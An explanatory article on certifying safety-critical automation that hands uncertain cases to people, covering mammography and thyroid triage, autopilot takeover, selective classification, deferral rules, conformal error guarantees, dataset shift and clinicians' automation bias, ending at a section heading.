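# Fixed accuracy thresholds with human fallback in the certification of safety-critical automation

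## What does it mean to fix a machine's accuracy and leave the rest to people?

A fixed accuracy threshold with human fallback divides dangerous work between a machine and a person. The machine acts alone once its measured accuracy reaches a set level, and a person handles whatever the machine leaves over. Developers have proposed this for reading medical scans, and autopilots and automated insulin pumps split their work with people in similar ways. The approach is attractive because a single number seems to determine where the machine should stop and the person should begin.

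"Human fallback" can mean that people handle certain cases or that they take over at certain moments. Software that reads scans decides some cases and sends others to a clinician, while an autopilot controls an aircraft continuously until a pilot takes over. These two kinds of fallback require very different things of the human.

### A scan and an autopilot

Most women who come for breast screening are healthy, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated a way to reduce that work. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that scores the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 mammograms that radiologists at one site had already read. Then they worked out what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the low-scoring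 exams. With the cutoff at 0.20, the machine clears 85,220 exams by itself and radiologists read the other 29,009. Coverage, the share of cases the machine decides, is therefore about 75%. The other exams are deferrals, cases the machine hands to a person.

The radiologist never sees the exams that the machine cleared. She reads the others as she usually would and decides whether to recall each patient. If she is unsure, she can look again or ask a colleague.

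*Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a pilot using the autopilot as having a "managerial role". The pilot dials in a heading, the system works out the bank angle it needs, and servos move the control surfaces. The pilot checks that the right mode has engaged, watches that the aircraft follows the intended track, and stays ready to fly by hand if the autopilot fails or someone has programmed it wrongly. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA's draft guidance on flightpath management still tells crews on autopilot to stay aware of the flightpath so that they can intervene.

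This pilot has to notice that something is wrong without being handed a case, work out what it is, and take over the aircraft in whatever state the autopilot has left it. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2001), a policy statement on certifying autopilots, describes how bad that state can be. Ice builds up on the wings and slowly reduces control, while the autopilot keeps compensating and the crew feels nothing in the controls. Eventually the autopilot can't compensate any further and disengages. The crew must then fly, without preparation, an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. The important measure here is takeover time, the time from a warning or failure to the person's effective action.

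### Which five per cent?

Suppose a maker says that its scan-reading machine is 95% accurate and that people handle the other 5%. That claim could describe at least two different machines.

Fixing a machine's accuracy may mean that it reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 of them wrong. The wrong outputs look like the rest, so nobody knows which scans to send to a clinician, and people handle none of the 500. Wrong outputs that come with no warning and no deferral are called silent errors.

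Or it may mean that the machine picks out 500 scans and defers them to people, who do handle them. But then 95% is the coverage, and we still don't know how many of the other 9,500 the machine got wrong.

The claim is reassuring only if the 500 deferred scans are exactly the 500 that the machine would have misread. If a machine would misread 500 scans and defers 500 at random, on average only 25 of its mistakes are among the deferred scans, and the other 475 go undetected. A useful system does better, but how much better depends on how closely its mistakes track the score that triggers deferral. This is usually a confidence score, and cases that score below a cutoff go to a person.

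Two machines with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review to reach the same target. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. For machine and reviewers together to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore needed about a third more human review, despite being slightly more accurate on its own. The exact shares depend on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be, but the gap shows that they could not have been predicted from the machines' accuracy alone.

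Continuous control has silent errors too. The FAA recounts an upset on an airliner in cruise that US accident investigators began looking into in 1991. The crew saw failure lights for the inertial navigation system, cross-checked their instruments, and found the aircraft in a steep bank to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered it, but nobody was hurt. The investigation found that a fault in the autopilot could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it. When an autopilot disconnects with an alarm, the pilot at least knows something is wrong.

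### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a machine gets right. It is a poor summary of a disease test because it combines two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test marks as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it marks as healthy. If 1% of people are ill, a test that marks everyone as healthy has an accuracy of 99% and a specificity of 100%, but a sensitivity of zero.

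Screening programmes have similar numbers. In the sample that Bernstein and colleagues used, 864 exams, or 0.76%, involved cancer, so declaring every woman healthy would have been 99.2% accurate. With its cutoff at 0.20, Mirai has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 75%, which makes it about 75% accurate if "send to a radiologist" counts as a verdict of "ill". An accuracy threshold of 90% would therefore pass a test that finds no cancers and fail Mirai, which flags about three quarters of them.

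A published case comes close to this. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest films from abnormal ones. In one study from India, which covered just over a million films, the counts imply an accuracy of 99.9%. The sensitivity was 66.7%, as the software passed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal films as normal. Calling every film normal would have been 99.7% accurate. The figures call for some caution because the reviewers reconstructed the counts from the reported rates and judged the study to be at high risk of bias, but the arithmetic would be much the same for any rare disease.

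Low overall accuracy need not rule a machine out, either. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a system that was worse than the average radiologist when it decided everything: on data from two new screening sites it found 84.6% of cancers against the radiologist's 87.2%, and its specificity was lower too. They then let it decide only the exams on which it was confident and referred the others. In that simulation, machine and radiologist together beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points of sensitivity and 1.0 of specificity. The machine was better than people on some exams, and its confidence score picked out enough of them. (The company that makes the system, Vara, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.)

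### The total error

What matters to patients is how often the whole arrangement goes wrong. For sorting tasks a short equation gives it:

**total error = coverage × accepted-case error + (1 − coverage) × human error on deferred cases**

Accepted-case error is the error rate among the cases the machine decides itself. Chatrath and colleagues write the same relation in terms of success.

If a machine has 90% coverage on 10,000 cases and a 1% error rate on the cases it accepts, it decides 9,000 cases and makes 90 errors. If people get 20% of the 1,000 deferred cases wrong, they add 200 errors, for a total of 290, or 2.9%. Implicitly assuming that people decide every deferred case correctly would give only 90 errors, or 0.9%.

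People decide a tenth of the cases but make more than two thirds of the errors. Halving their error rate would reduce the total to 190 errors, while halving the machine's would reduce it only to 245.

The 20% human error rate is only an illustration and may look harsh for trained professionals, but a clinician's everyday error rate cannot simply replace it. Chatrath and colleagues point out that deferred cases may be systematically harder, and that the human success rate may shift whenever the cutoff moves. They also calculate how high the human error rate can be before the whole arrangement misses its target. In the example, a target of 2% total error allows 110 human errors in 1,000 deferred cases, and a target of 1% allows ten.

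A study can report on deferral without measuring how well people handle the deferred cases. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines "risk reduction" as the proportion of errors that deferral removes from the cases the machine decides. A machine that deferred everything would score 100% on that measure, however badly the clinicians then did. The paper also defines coverage, which would expose such an extreme case, but neither formula includes the clinicians' mistakes.

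### What the equation leaves out

The equation counts all errors equally. The mammography data show how much this can hide. The table applies the 0.20 cutoff and keeps the radiologists' original decisions on the exams they would still have read. Its totals sum the counts that Bernstein and colleagues report.

| | Radiologists read every exam | Machine clears low scores, radiologists read the rest |
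|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 148 | 289 |
| Recalls without cancer | 9,176 | 3,373 |
| All errors | 9,324 (8.2%) | 3,662 (3.2%) |

Total error falls by more than half, but the number of missed cancers nearly doubles. The accepted-case error doesn't reveal this increase because cancer was rare in the sample. Only 0.26% of the cleared exams involved cancer, but that amounts to 223 exams, a quarter of all the cancers in the sample. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these in ordinary practice, but they had caught the other 141. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, which the equation doesn't account for. Chatrath and colleagues handle severity through a separate constraint, such as a cap on the probability of a specified severe event. Aviation regulators grade failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

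The equation also leaves out time. A correct reading of a mammogram is still correct an hour later, but the correct recovery from a steep bank is useless if it starts too late. Nor does an autopilot produce countable cases. The nearest equivalent to the equation would multiply how often the autopilot fails by the chance that the pilot does not recover in time, and that chance differs greatly between a failure that triggers an alarm and a slow, silent roll.

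The equation also treats human error as fixed, though the machine may change it. Radiologists who read fewer exams, with a higher proportion of cancers among them, might catch some cancers they used to miss, but they might also recall more healthy women. Bernstein and colleagues account for the possible benefit by assuming that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had missed among the exams still sent to them. This reduces the net loss at the 0.20 cutoff from 141 cancers to 121. At a stricter cutoff of 0.05, the machine clears 36% of exams, and the same assumption reduces the net loss to zero. Without it, the loss would be 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. The researchers say that the 30% is hypothetical and the true rate is unknown, so the finding of "no additional missed cancers" depends on an untested assumption. Leibig and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving human–AI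 interaction out of their simulation.

When the FAA proposed earlier warnings of autopilot trouble, one commenter objected that crews would come to depend on the warnings and watch the aircraft less. The FAA disagreed, saying that alerts add to vigilance and that other cockpit alerts had improved safety. It also conceded that pilots sometimes miss cues, even obvious ones.

### What certification is

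Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the rules for its maker's stated use. The maker supplies evidence such as analyses and tests, and the regulator checks it against the rule and approves the design together with its limits. For autopilots on large US airliners, the rule is *Flight guidance system* in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes an acceptable way to show compliance with parts of it. The rule's first requirements concern override, a person's ability to stop, reverse or replace what the automation does. Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel, and the maker must assess the effects of the autopilot failing to disengage on command.

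An accuracy score alone could not justify this kind of approval, because the same machine can have different effects in different places. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* found that software that took over the clear-cut MRI scans would have cut radiologists' workload by 20% at one centre, by 10% at another and not at all at a third. The person is also part of what the regulator approves. The FAA had traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce workload but do not relieve the crew of responsibility for the flight path. Its guidance called for at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times, so approval depended on the pilot noticing problems. By 2001, accidents and incidents had persuaded the FAA that it could not count on crews to detect improper autopilot behaviour from the feel and sound of the aircraft alone.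 It asked for better alerts, and its 2014 circular now incorporates that guidance. A better accuracy figure for the autopilot would not have revealed this weakness, because the problem was what the crew could perceive.

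## How does a machine decide which cases to hand over?

The idea of handing over cases that score below a confidence cutoff was already about 60 years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They left a finished classifier unchanged and added a second function that either passes on the classifier's answer or withholds it.

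### Setting a cutoff

To choose a cutoff, a developer needs cases with known answers that were not used in training. The machine scores each case. The developer then picks a cutoff, calculates the coverage and the error rate on accepted cases, and repeats the calculation for other cutoffs.

Suppose ten scans score 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.55, and the machine misreads the ones at 0.93, 0.70 and 0.55.

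| Cutoff | Scans the machine decides | Coverage | Errors | Accepted-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The error rate usually rises as the machine accepts more cases, but it can fall in places. Here, raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.90 increases the error rate on accepted cases, because the machine hands over two scans it had read correctly and keeps the one it misread with a score of 0.93.

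The curve becomes smoother with more cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports such a curve for an image classifier on 10,000 test images. The table below divides the paper's counts into slices, starting with the images on which the classifier was most confident.

| Slice | Errors in the slice | Error rate in the slice | Accepted-case error if the machine decides everything down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
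| First 5,000 images | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Next 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Next 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 | 183 | 18.3% | 3.1% |
| Last 1,000 | 427 | 42.7% | 7.1% |

The last tenth of the images contains 60% of the errors. The method is appealing because handing those 1,000 images to people would cut the machine's error rate by more than half.

How well a machine chooses which cases to hand over depends on the score it uses to rank them. The simplest score is the network's highest output. A classifying network typically outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers sum to one, so they look like probabilities. They needn't be accurate probabilities, because only the order of the cases matters at this stage. Researchers have tried more elaborate scores, such as how much the answer varies when the software randomly switches off parts of the network, or how much several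 separately trained networks disagree.

The more elaborate scores don't reliably do better than the top output. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at 60% coverage the error rate on accepted images was 10% with the top output and more than 20% with the switching-off method. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to tell benign thyroid nodules from malignant ones and deferred the images on which the networks disagreed. A score based on the top output ranked the errors better than disagreement did.

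### Chow's rule

A risk–coverage curve leaves open which cutoff to choose. For that, someone has to put a price on deferral. Chow described the best rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the derivation is short. Say that an error costs 1 and that sending a case to a person costs d, and suppose for now that the person always gets it right. If the machine's answer on a particular case has a probability m of being wrong, then acting on it costs m on average, and deferring costs d. Therefore:

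**defer when m > d**

If handing a case to a human is a tenth as bad as making an error, the machine should keep every case it is at least 90% likely to get right and hand over the rest.

The rule depends on the error probability of the individual case, which is easily confused with the accepted-case error, an average. In the *ShiftGuard* data, the accepted-case error at 90% coverage is only 3.1%, but the last 1,000 images accepted to reach that coverage have an error rate of 18.3%. If d = 0.1, that rate is too high to justify accepting them, and Chow's rule would stop near 80% coverage.

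Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the deferral rate alone. If the developer tightens the rule from m > 11% to m > 10% and sends another 100 cases to people, the machine would have got between 10 and 11 of those wrong. Adding up such steps gives the whole risk–coverage curve, so a hospital could calculate it by counting deferrals, without knowing the right answer to any case.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes giving each class its own cutoff instead.

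### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers take time and get some cases wrong. If a review costs r, and the person has a probability h of misjudging this particular case, then deferring it costs r + h. The rule becomes:

**defer when m − h > r**

This can reverse the order in which cases should go to people. Take r = 0.05. On a blurred scan, the machine has a 30% chance of error and the radiologist 28%. The machine should keep this scan, because review would lower the chance of error by only 0.02, which is less than r. On a clear scan with an unusual feature, the machine has a 10% chance of error and the radiologist 1%. This scan should go to the radiologist, because review would lower the chance of error by 0.09. A confidence cutoff would defer the blurred scan first, because the machine is more likely to be wrong about it.

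The total-error equation in the previous section uses one average human error rate for all deferred cases. To decide which cases to defer, the developer needs to know how the human error rate varies from case to case, which is much harder to find out than the average.

### Two cutoffs

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) assign a penalty of 10 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and, in one setting, 0.5 to a review. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. If the machine calls her healthy, the expected penalty is 10p, and if it calls her ill, the expected penalty is 1 − p. With a perfect reviewer, deferral is the best choice when both of these exceed 0.5, which happens when p is between 5% and 50%. Below 5% the machine should clear the patient, and above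 50% it should flag her.

The machine uses two cutoffs for the probability of illness and hands the cases between them to the reviewer. These cutoffs are far from symmetric around 50%. The machine refers a patient with a 10% chance of illness to the reviewer but decides the case itself when the chance is 60%.

If the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, whether the patient is ill or healthy, a review costs 0.5 plus a tenth of what the mistake would cost, and the same calculation puts the cutoffs at about 7% and 21%. This fairly ordinary error rate shrinks the band by two thirds. In their benchmark, Singh and colleagues found that deferral saved money only when the reviewers' error rate was below 18%.

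Reviewers also have limited time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) looks for the best pair of cutoffs when people can review only a fixed number of cases. If all errors are equally serious, people should review the cases nearest to p = 50%. A perfect review there prevents half an error on average, compared with a twentieth of an error at 95%. In the paper's simulations, most scores lie close to 0 or 1, and additional review beyond a certain point achieves very little. The analysis assumes perfect reviewers and accurate probabilities, so it gives an upper limit on what review can do.

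The thyroid study applies a two-cutoff policy to real images. First, any image on which the five networks disagree too much goes to a radiologist. The remaining images get a "no biopsy" suggestion if the probability of cancer is low enough and a biopsy recommendation if it is high enough. Those in between also go to the radiologist. Sadib and colleagues set the two cutoffs so that, on a tuning set of 400 images, at least 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions and 95% of the biopsy recommendations were right.

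Of 5,000 images, the policy sent 31% to radiologists, recommended a biopsy for 60% and recommended no biopsy for 9%. Only 14 of the 3,574 malignant images got a "no biopsy" recommendation. But the cutoffs were unstable, evidently because 400 images were too few to set them reliably. When the researchers repeated the procedure on five splits of the same dataset, the lower cutoff ranged from 1% to 38%, and the share of images sent to radiologists ranged from 23% to 39%. That variation would matter to a hospital planning its radiologists' hours.

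### Learning to defer

A confidence score contains no information about h, the chance that the person gets this case wrong. Learning to defer tries to supply that information by training the machine on the person's own answers alongside the correct ones, so that it learns which cases that person tends to get right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the best possible router sends each case to whichever option has the lowest expected loss plus fee. With one machine and one person, this is the same rule as before, m − h > r.

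Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two ways of training such a system. A developer can train the classifier and the deferral function together, which lets the classifier specialize in cases people find hard. She can also keep a finished classifier and train only the deferral function, which would suit a product already in use.

The true penalty for a routing decision jumps when a case switches from machine to person, and standard training methods can't minimise a function like that. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, and a poor substitute leads to the wrong routing. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with two experts and an optional piece of advice. The first expert's penalty is 0.10 without the advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The router should choose the first expert and skip the advice. A natural-looking substitute leads it to choose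 the second, because the 0.90 penalty counts against the first expert even though nobody would choose that combination.

The method also needs many cases that the same people have already decided, and it learns how well they performed at the time. The router's information becomes outdated if they get better, worse or more tired, or if they behave differently once they know that the machine has sent them only hard cases.

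### What a guarantee promises

The error rates so far describe the cases that somebody happened to test. A regulator would want to know about future ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv provide a guarantee of this kind. The user chooses a target for the accepted-case error and a small permitted probability of failure. The algorithm searches through the cutoffs, calculates an upper bound on the true accepted-case error for each one, and looks for the cutoff with the most coverage whose bound stays below the target. If the labelled cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same population, the true error exceeds the bound with at most the permitted probability.

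One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The target error rate was 1%, with a permitted 0.1% probability of exceeding it. On a fresh set of images, the machine accepted 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. This is a good result for a classifier that got more than 6% wrong when it had to answer everything.

The bound comes from the chance that n accepted cases in a row are all correct. If the true error rate is 1%, that chance is 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A tester who checks 299 randomly chosen accepted cases and finds no errors can therefore claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a machine with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than one time in twenty. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate takes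 about ten times as many cases, which is manageable for most diagnostic software but infeasible for the failure rates that aviation requires.

Several things push the number up:

- A single error among the tested cases raises the requirement for a 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two errors raise it to 628.
- The 299 assumes that the developer fixed the cutoff in advance. If she tries many cutoffs on the same cases and keeps the best, some of its success will be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of cutoffs their search tries. With 5,000 labelled cases the search takes 13 steps, and the clean run needed grows to 554.
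- Healthy patients don't count towards a claim about ill ones. To show that a machine misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the tester needs 299 cancers, all of them caught. In the mammography sample of Bernstein and colleagues 0.76% of exams involved cancer, so collecting that many would take about 40,000 exams.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a newer method that gets by with fewer cases, because it makes a weaker promise. *CARE* (2026), which uses it to limit errors in machine-written medical summaries, gives the formula. Each calibration case gets a loss between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the least strict setting that satisfies

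**(total loss on n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target**

The formula adds 1 because it conservatively counts the next case as a complete failure. If the calibration cases contain no errors, 99 of them are enough for a target of 1%.

The 99 cases give a weaker guarantee than the 299 did. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over both the next case and the calibration data. Across many hospitals, each with its own random calibration set, the average loss will stay within 1%. But any one hospital has only one calibration set, which may by chance contain unusually few errors. A machine with a true error rate of 2% will make no errors in 99 cases about 14% of the time, and none in 299 about 0.2% of the time.

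The original method requires a loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter, but in deferral the error rate among accepted cases can rise. In the ten invented scans, it rose from 14% to 20% when the cutoff went up. A developer can avoid the problem by controlling accepted errors as a share of all cases, which never rises with a higher cutoff. But a machine that accepts very few cases scores well on that measure even if it gets most of them wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can rise as well as fall. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how much the risk changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration set.

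How hard the target is to meet also matters. *ShiftGuard* tests error targets of 5% and 10% on a classifier whose overall error is 7.1%, so on that sample the machine could meet the 10% target by accepting every image. With the 5% target, the machine used the entropy score, which measures how evenly the network spreads its output over the classes, and accepted 85% of images with an error of 2.1%.

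### Averages and rare classes

All of these guarantees concern averages over cases like those in the calibration set. They don't establish how reliable the machine is for an individual patient, and an average can be acceptable even if the machine fails an entire group of patients.

Singh and colleagues measured how bad this gets. They used conformal prediction, the method from which conformal risk control developed. It returns a set of possible labels, such as "healthy", "ill" or both, that is guaranteed to contain the correct label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The machine defers whenever the set does not contain exactly one label. Across 15 datasets with a rare, high-stakes class, sets with a 90% guarantee over all cases contained the correct label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases. On a dataset of faults in truck air-pressure systems, some models' sets contained the correct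 label for just 0.8% of the real failures. Failures made up 1.7% of the cases, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

The remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each class, using only cases of that class. This raised the figure for the rare class from 30.5% to 92.2%, and also raised the share of deferred cases from 12.5% to 38.3%. Tripling the amount of human review is a heavy burden, but the earlier method required less review because it didn't account for the cases that people cared about most.

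Separate cutoffs also allow error limits to hold when a disease becomes rarer or more common. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) sets one limit for each of two classes, and both continue to hold as long as ill and healthy patients each resemble their counterparts in the calibration data.

Grouping by class doesn't help with errors too rare to appear in the calibration data. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 299 cases has a 3% chance of containing one. The tester would have to know about the danger beforehand and collect examples of it.

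### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar cases

Deferral catches a mistake only if the classifier's confidence score is below the cutoff. In the *ShiftGuard* data, 8 errors are among the 5,000 images on which the classifier was most confident. Raising the cutoff enough to catch them would mean having people review more than half of all the images. In practice these errors would go undetected, and the only protection against them is that they are rare.

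A classifier may make many more confident errors on kinds of input it has never seen. A typical classifier divides 100% of the probability among the classes it knows, even if a scan shows some other disease or the wrong organ, and one of those classes can still receive most of it.

One possible defence is to measure how much a new image differs from the training images. *ShiftGuard* tests one such score, based on the distance between image features. Used alone, it performs much worse on ordinary images. The first 5,000 contain 48 errors instead of 8, and with a 5% target the machine can decide only 62% of the images instead of 85%. A hospital using this score alone would get worse results on ordinary scans every day and benefit only on the occasional strange scan.

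As another defence, Singh and colleagues suggest deferring a case when its label set is empty, which they regard as a sign that the case is atypical. I doubt that this works with their score, which is one minus the model's own probability for each label. If the model gives an unfamiliar case a 99% probability of "healthy", the case gets exactly one label and the machine decides it. With only two labels, the set is empty when neither label has a high probability, so this rule mostly picks out ordinary uncertainty.

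### Moving to another hospital

After building their thyroid policy, Sadib and colleagues applied it unchanged to 614 images from a second public dataset. The share of images sent to radiologists rose from 31% to 63%, and the share of biopsy recommendations that were correct fell from 95% to 62%.

Part of this is due to the share of malignant images, which fell from 71% in the first dataset to 38% in the second. Recommendations to biopsy are more often wrong when fewer nodules are malignant, even if the machine reads each type of nodule as well as before. I estimate from the published counts that, with the original performance on each class and 38% malignant images, about 83% of the biopsy recommendations would have been correct and radiologists would have received about 44% of the images. The changed mix therefore accounts for less than half of either change. The rest came from the images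 themselves, and perhaps partly from how the researchers prepared them, because the two datasets marked the position of the nodules differently.

The networks disagreed more often on the unfamiliar images and more images went to radiologists, but not enough did. Of the 221 images that still got a biopsy recommendation, 83 were benign. A stricter version of the policy, which the researchers had chosen for this test in advance, raised the share of correct recommendations to 77%, but it sent 84% of the images to radiologists, leaving only 16% to be handled automatically.

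No malignant image got a "no biopsy" suggestion under either version, but only six images got that suggestion. By the same calculation that gave 299, six cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examines the same problem using tissue images for cancer detection, with test images from a different hospital system, and simpler data with artificial distortions. It compares each classifier with an ideal one of equal accuracy that ranks all its mistakes below its correct answers. As the data move further from the training data, the real classifiers fall further behind the ideal and become "over-confidently wrong". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes these experiments, concludes that deferral then "no longer isolates easy inputs".

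Not all the evidence supports this. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to trace blood vessels in images of the retina and tested it on two other datasets, where the overlap between its tracings and the experts' dropped by 6.5 points. The uncertainty score was still good at telling wrong pixels from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its performance stayed above 0.83, compared with 0.88 on the original data. I give this less weight than the thyroid result because the datasets are small and deferring single pixels is different from deferring patients.

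The studies are compatible because a shift in the data can do two kinds of damage. It can scramble the ranking, so that wrong answers no longer have lower scores than right ones. Or it can leave the ranking intact and raise the error rate at every score, as seems to have happened in the retina study. In that case the score is still useful, but the old cutoff lets through more errors than before, so the system no longer meets its approved accuracy.

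### Recalibration and monitoring

If the machine's scores still rank cases in the right order, a hospital can collect local cases with known answers and use them to set a new cutoff. Otherwise, moving the cutoff won't help much, and the hospital needs a better score or a different machine.

Temperature scaling, the usual method for correcting confidence scores, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the probabilities more realistic but barely changes how the cases rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that it did not close the gap to the ideal classifier, and Maganti found that it did not improve deferral. A developer who reports better calibration has therefore not shown that the machine defers the right cases.

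In general, a hospital can't adjust the machine using only its own unlabelled scans. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot support useful guarantees for every class. Two hospitals could have exactly the same mix of images but differ in which ones show disease, and the images alone would not reveal the difference. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) also warns that conformal guarantees do not automatically hold when medical data change.

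*Certify or Refuse* (2026) can do more by making assumptions about the two sites. It assumes that a given kind of case is equally hard at both, and that no kind is more common at the new site by more than a set factor. It then uses labelled cases from the old site and unlabelled cases from the new one to either certify a cutoff for the new site or refuse to. It never certifies a policy that defers every case, whereas *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* counts such a policy as meeting both error limits. I think *Certify or Refuse* has the better convention, because a machine that defers every case is no use to the hospital that bought it. But a cautious hospital would most want to know whether cases really are equally hard at both sites, and the method assumes this without testing it.

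After installation, the easiest thing to monitor is the deferral rate, the share of cases the machine hands over, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A jump from 31% to 63% would be an obvious warning. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the machine is still working properly, because a machine that has started making errors with high confidence may defer no more often than before.

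To measure the error rate on accepted cases directly, a clinician has to re-read a random sample of them, and the sample sizes from above apply again. People already produce answers for the deferred cases every day, but those cases can't be used instead because they are by design the ones on which the machine was unsure. At one re-read case a day, it would take 299 days without a single error to support a claim of less than 1%, and the scanner or the patients may well have changed by then. At ten a day, it would take a month.

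## How well do people judge the cases handed to them?

Like many studies of deferral, the breast-screening simulations by Leibig and colleagues and by Bernstein and colleagues reused decisions that radiologists had made without a machine. This assumes that clinicians decide the cases a machine hands them just as they would have without the machine.

### A test with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat acute respiratory failure in hospital. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs a different treatment (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively). The researchers wrote up 45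 real cases, each with the patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to settle the diagnosis.

Each clinician treated nine of these patients in an online survey, the first three without a model's help. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's scores for all three causes and 134 to see the same display with some scores missing. Where a score was missing, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of 135, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

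The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 decisions.

| | No machine | All scores shown | Mostly wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores did a lot of damage. Withholding them stopped the unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed treatments, which stayed about 11 points above the level without a machine. The researchers note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in respiratory failure.

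They offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a hint that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that it was not one. Or the causes with scores may have come to mind more easily and crowded out the one without. If the second explanation is right, the problem may be smaller when a machine hands over the whole case without showing any output.

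The overall drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments is. That rise should still be treated with caution, because the researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as their outcome in advance, and it recovered almost completely, to 62% with withheld scores compared with 63% without a machine. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but not significantly. Everyone did the three unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any change from that baseline.

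The setting was also artificial, since no patients were at risk and a real machine has to decide what to withhold without access to the true diagnoses. The clinicians had very little training with the tool. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among those who had never used decision-support software in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

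### Hard for the machine, hard for people

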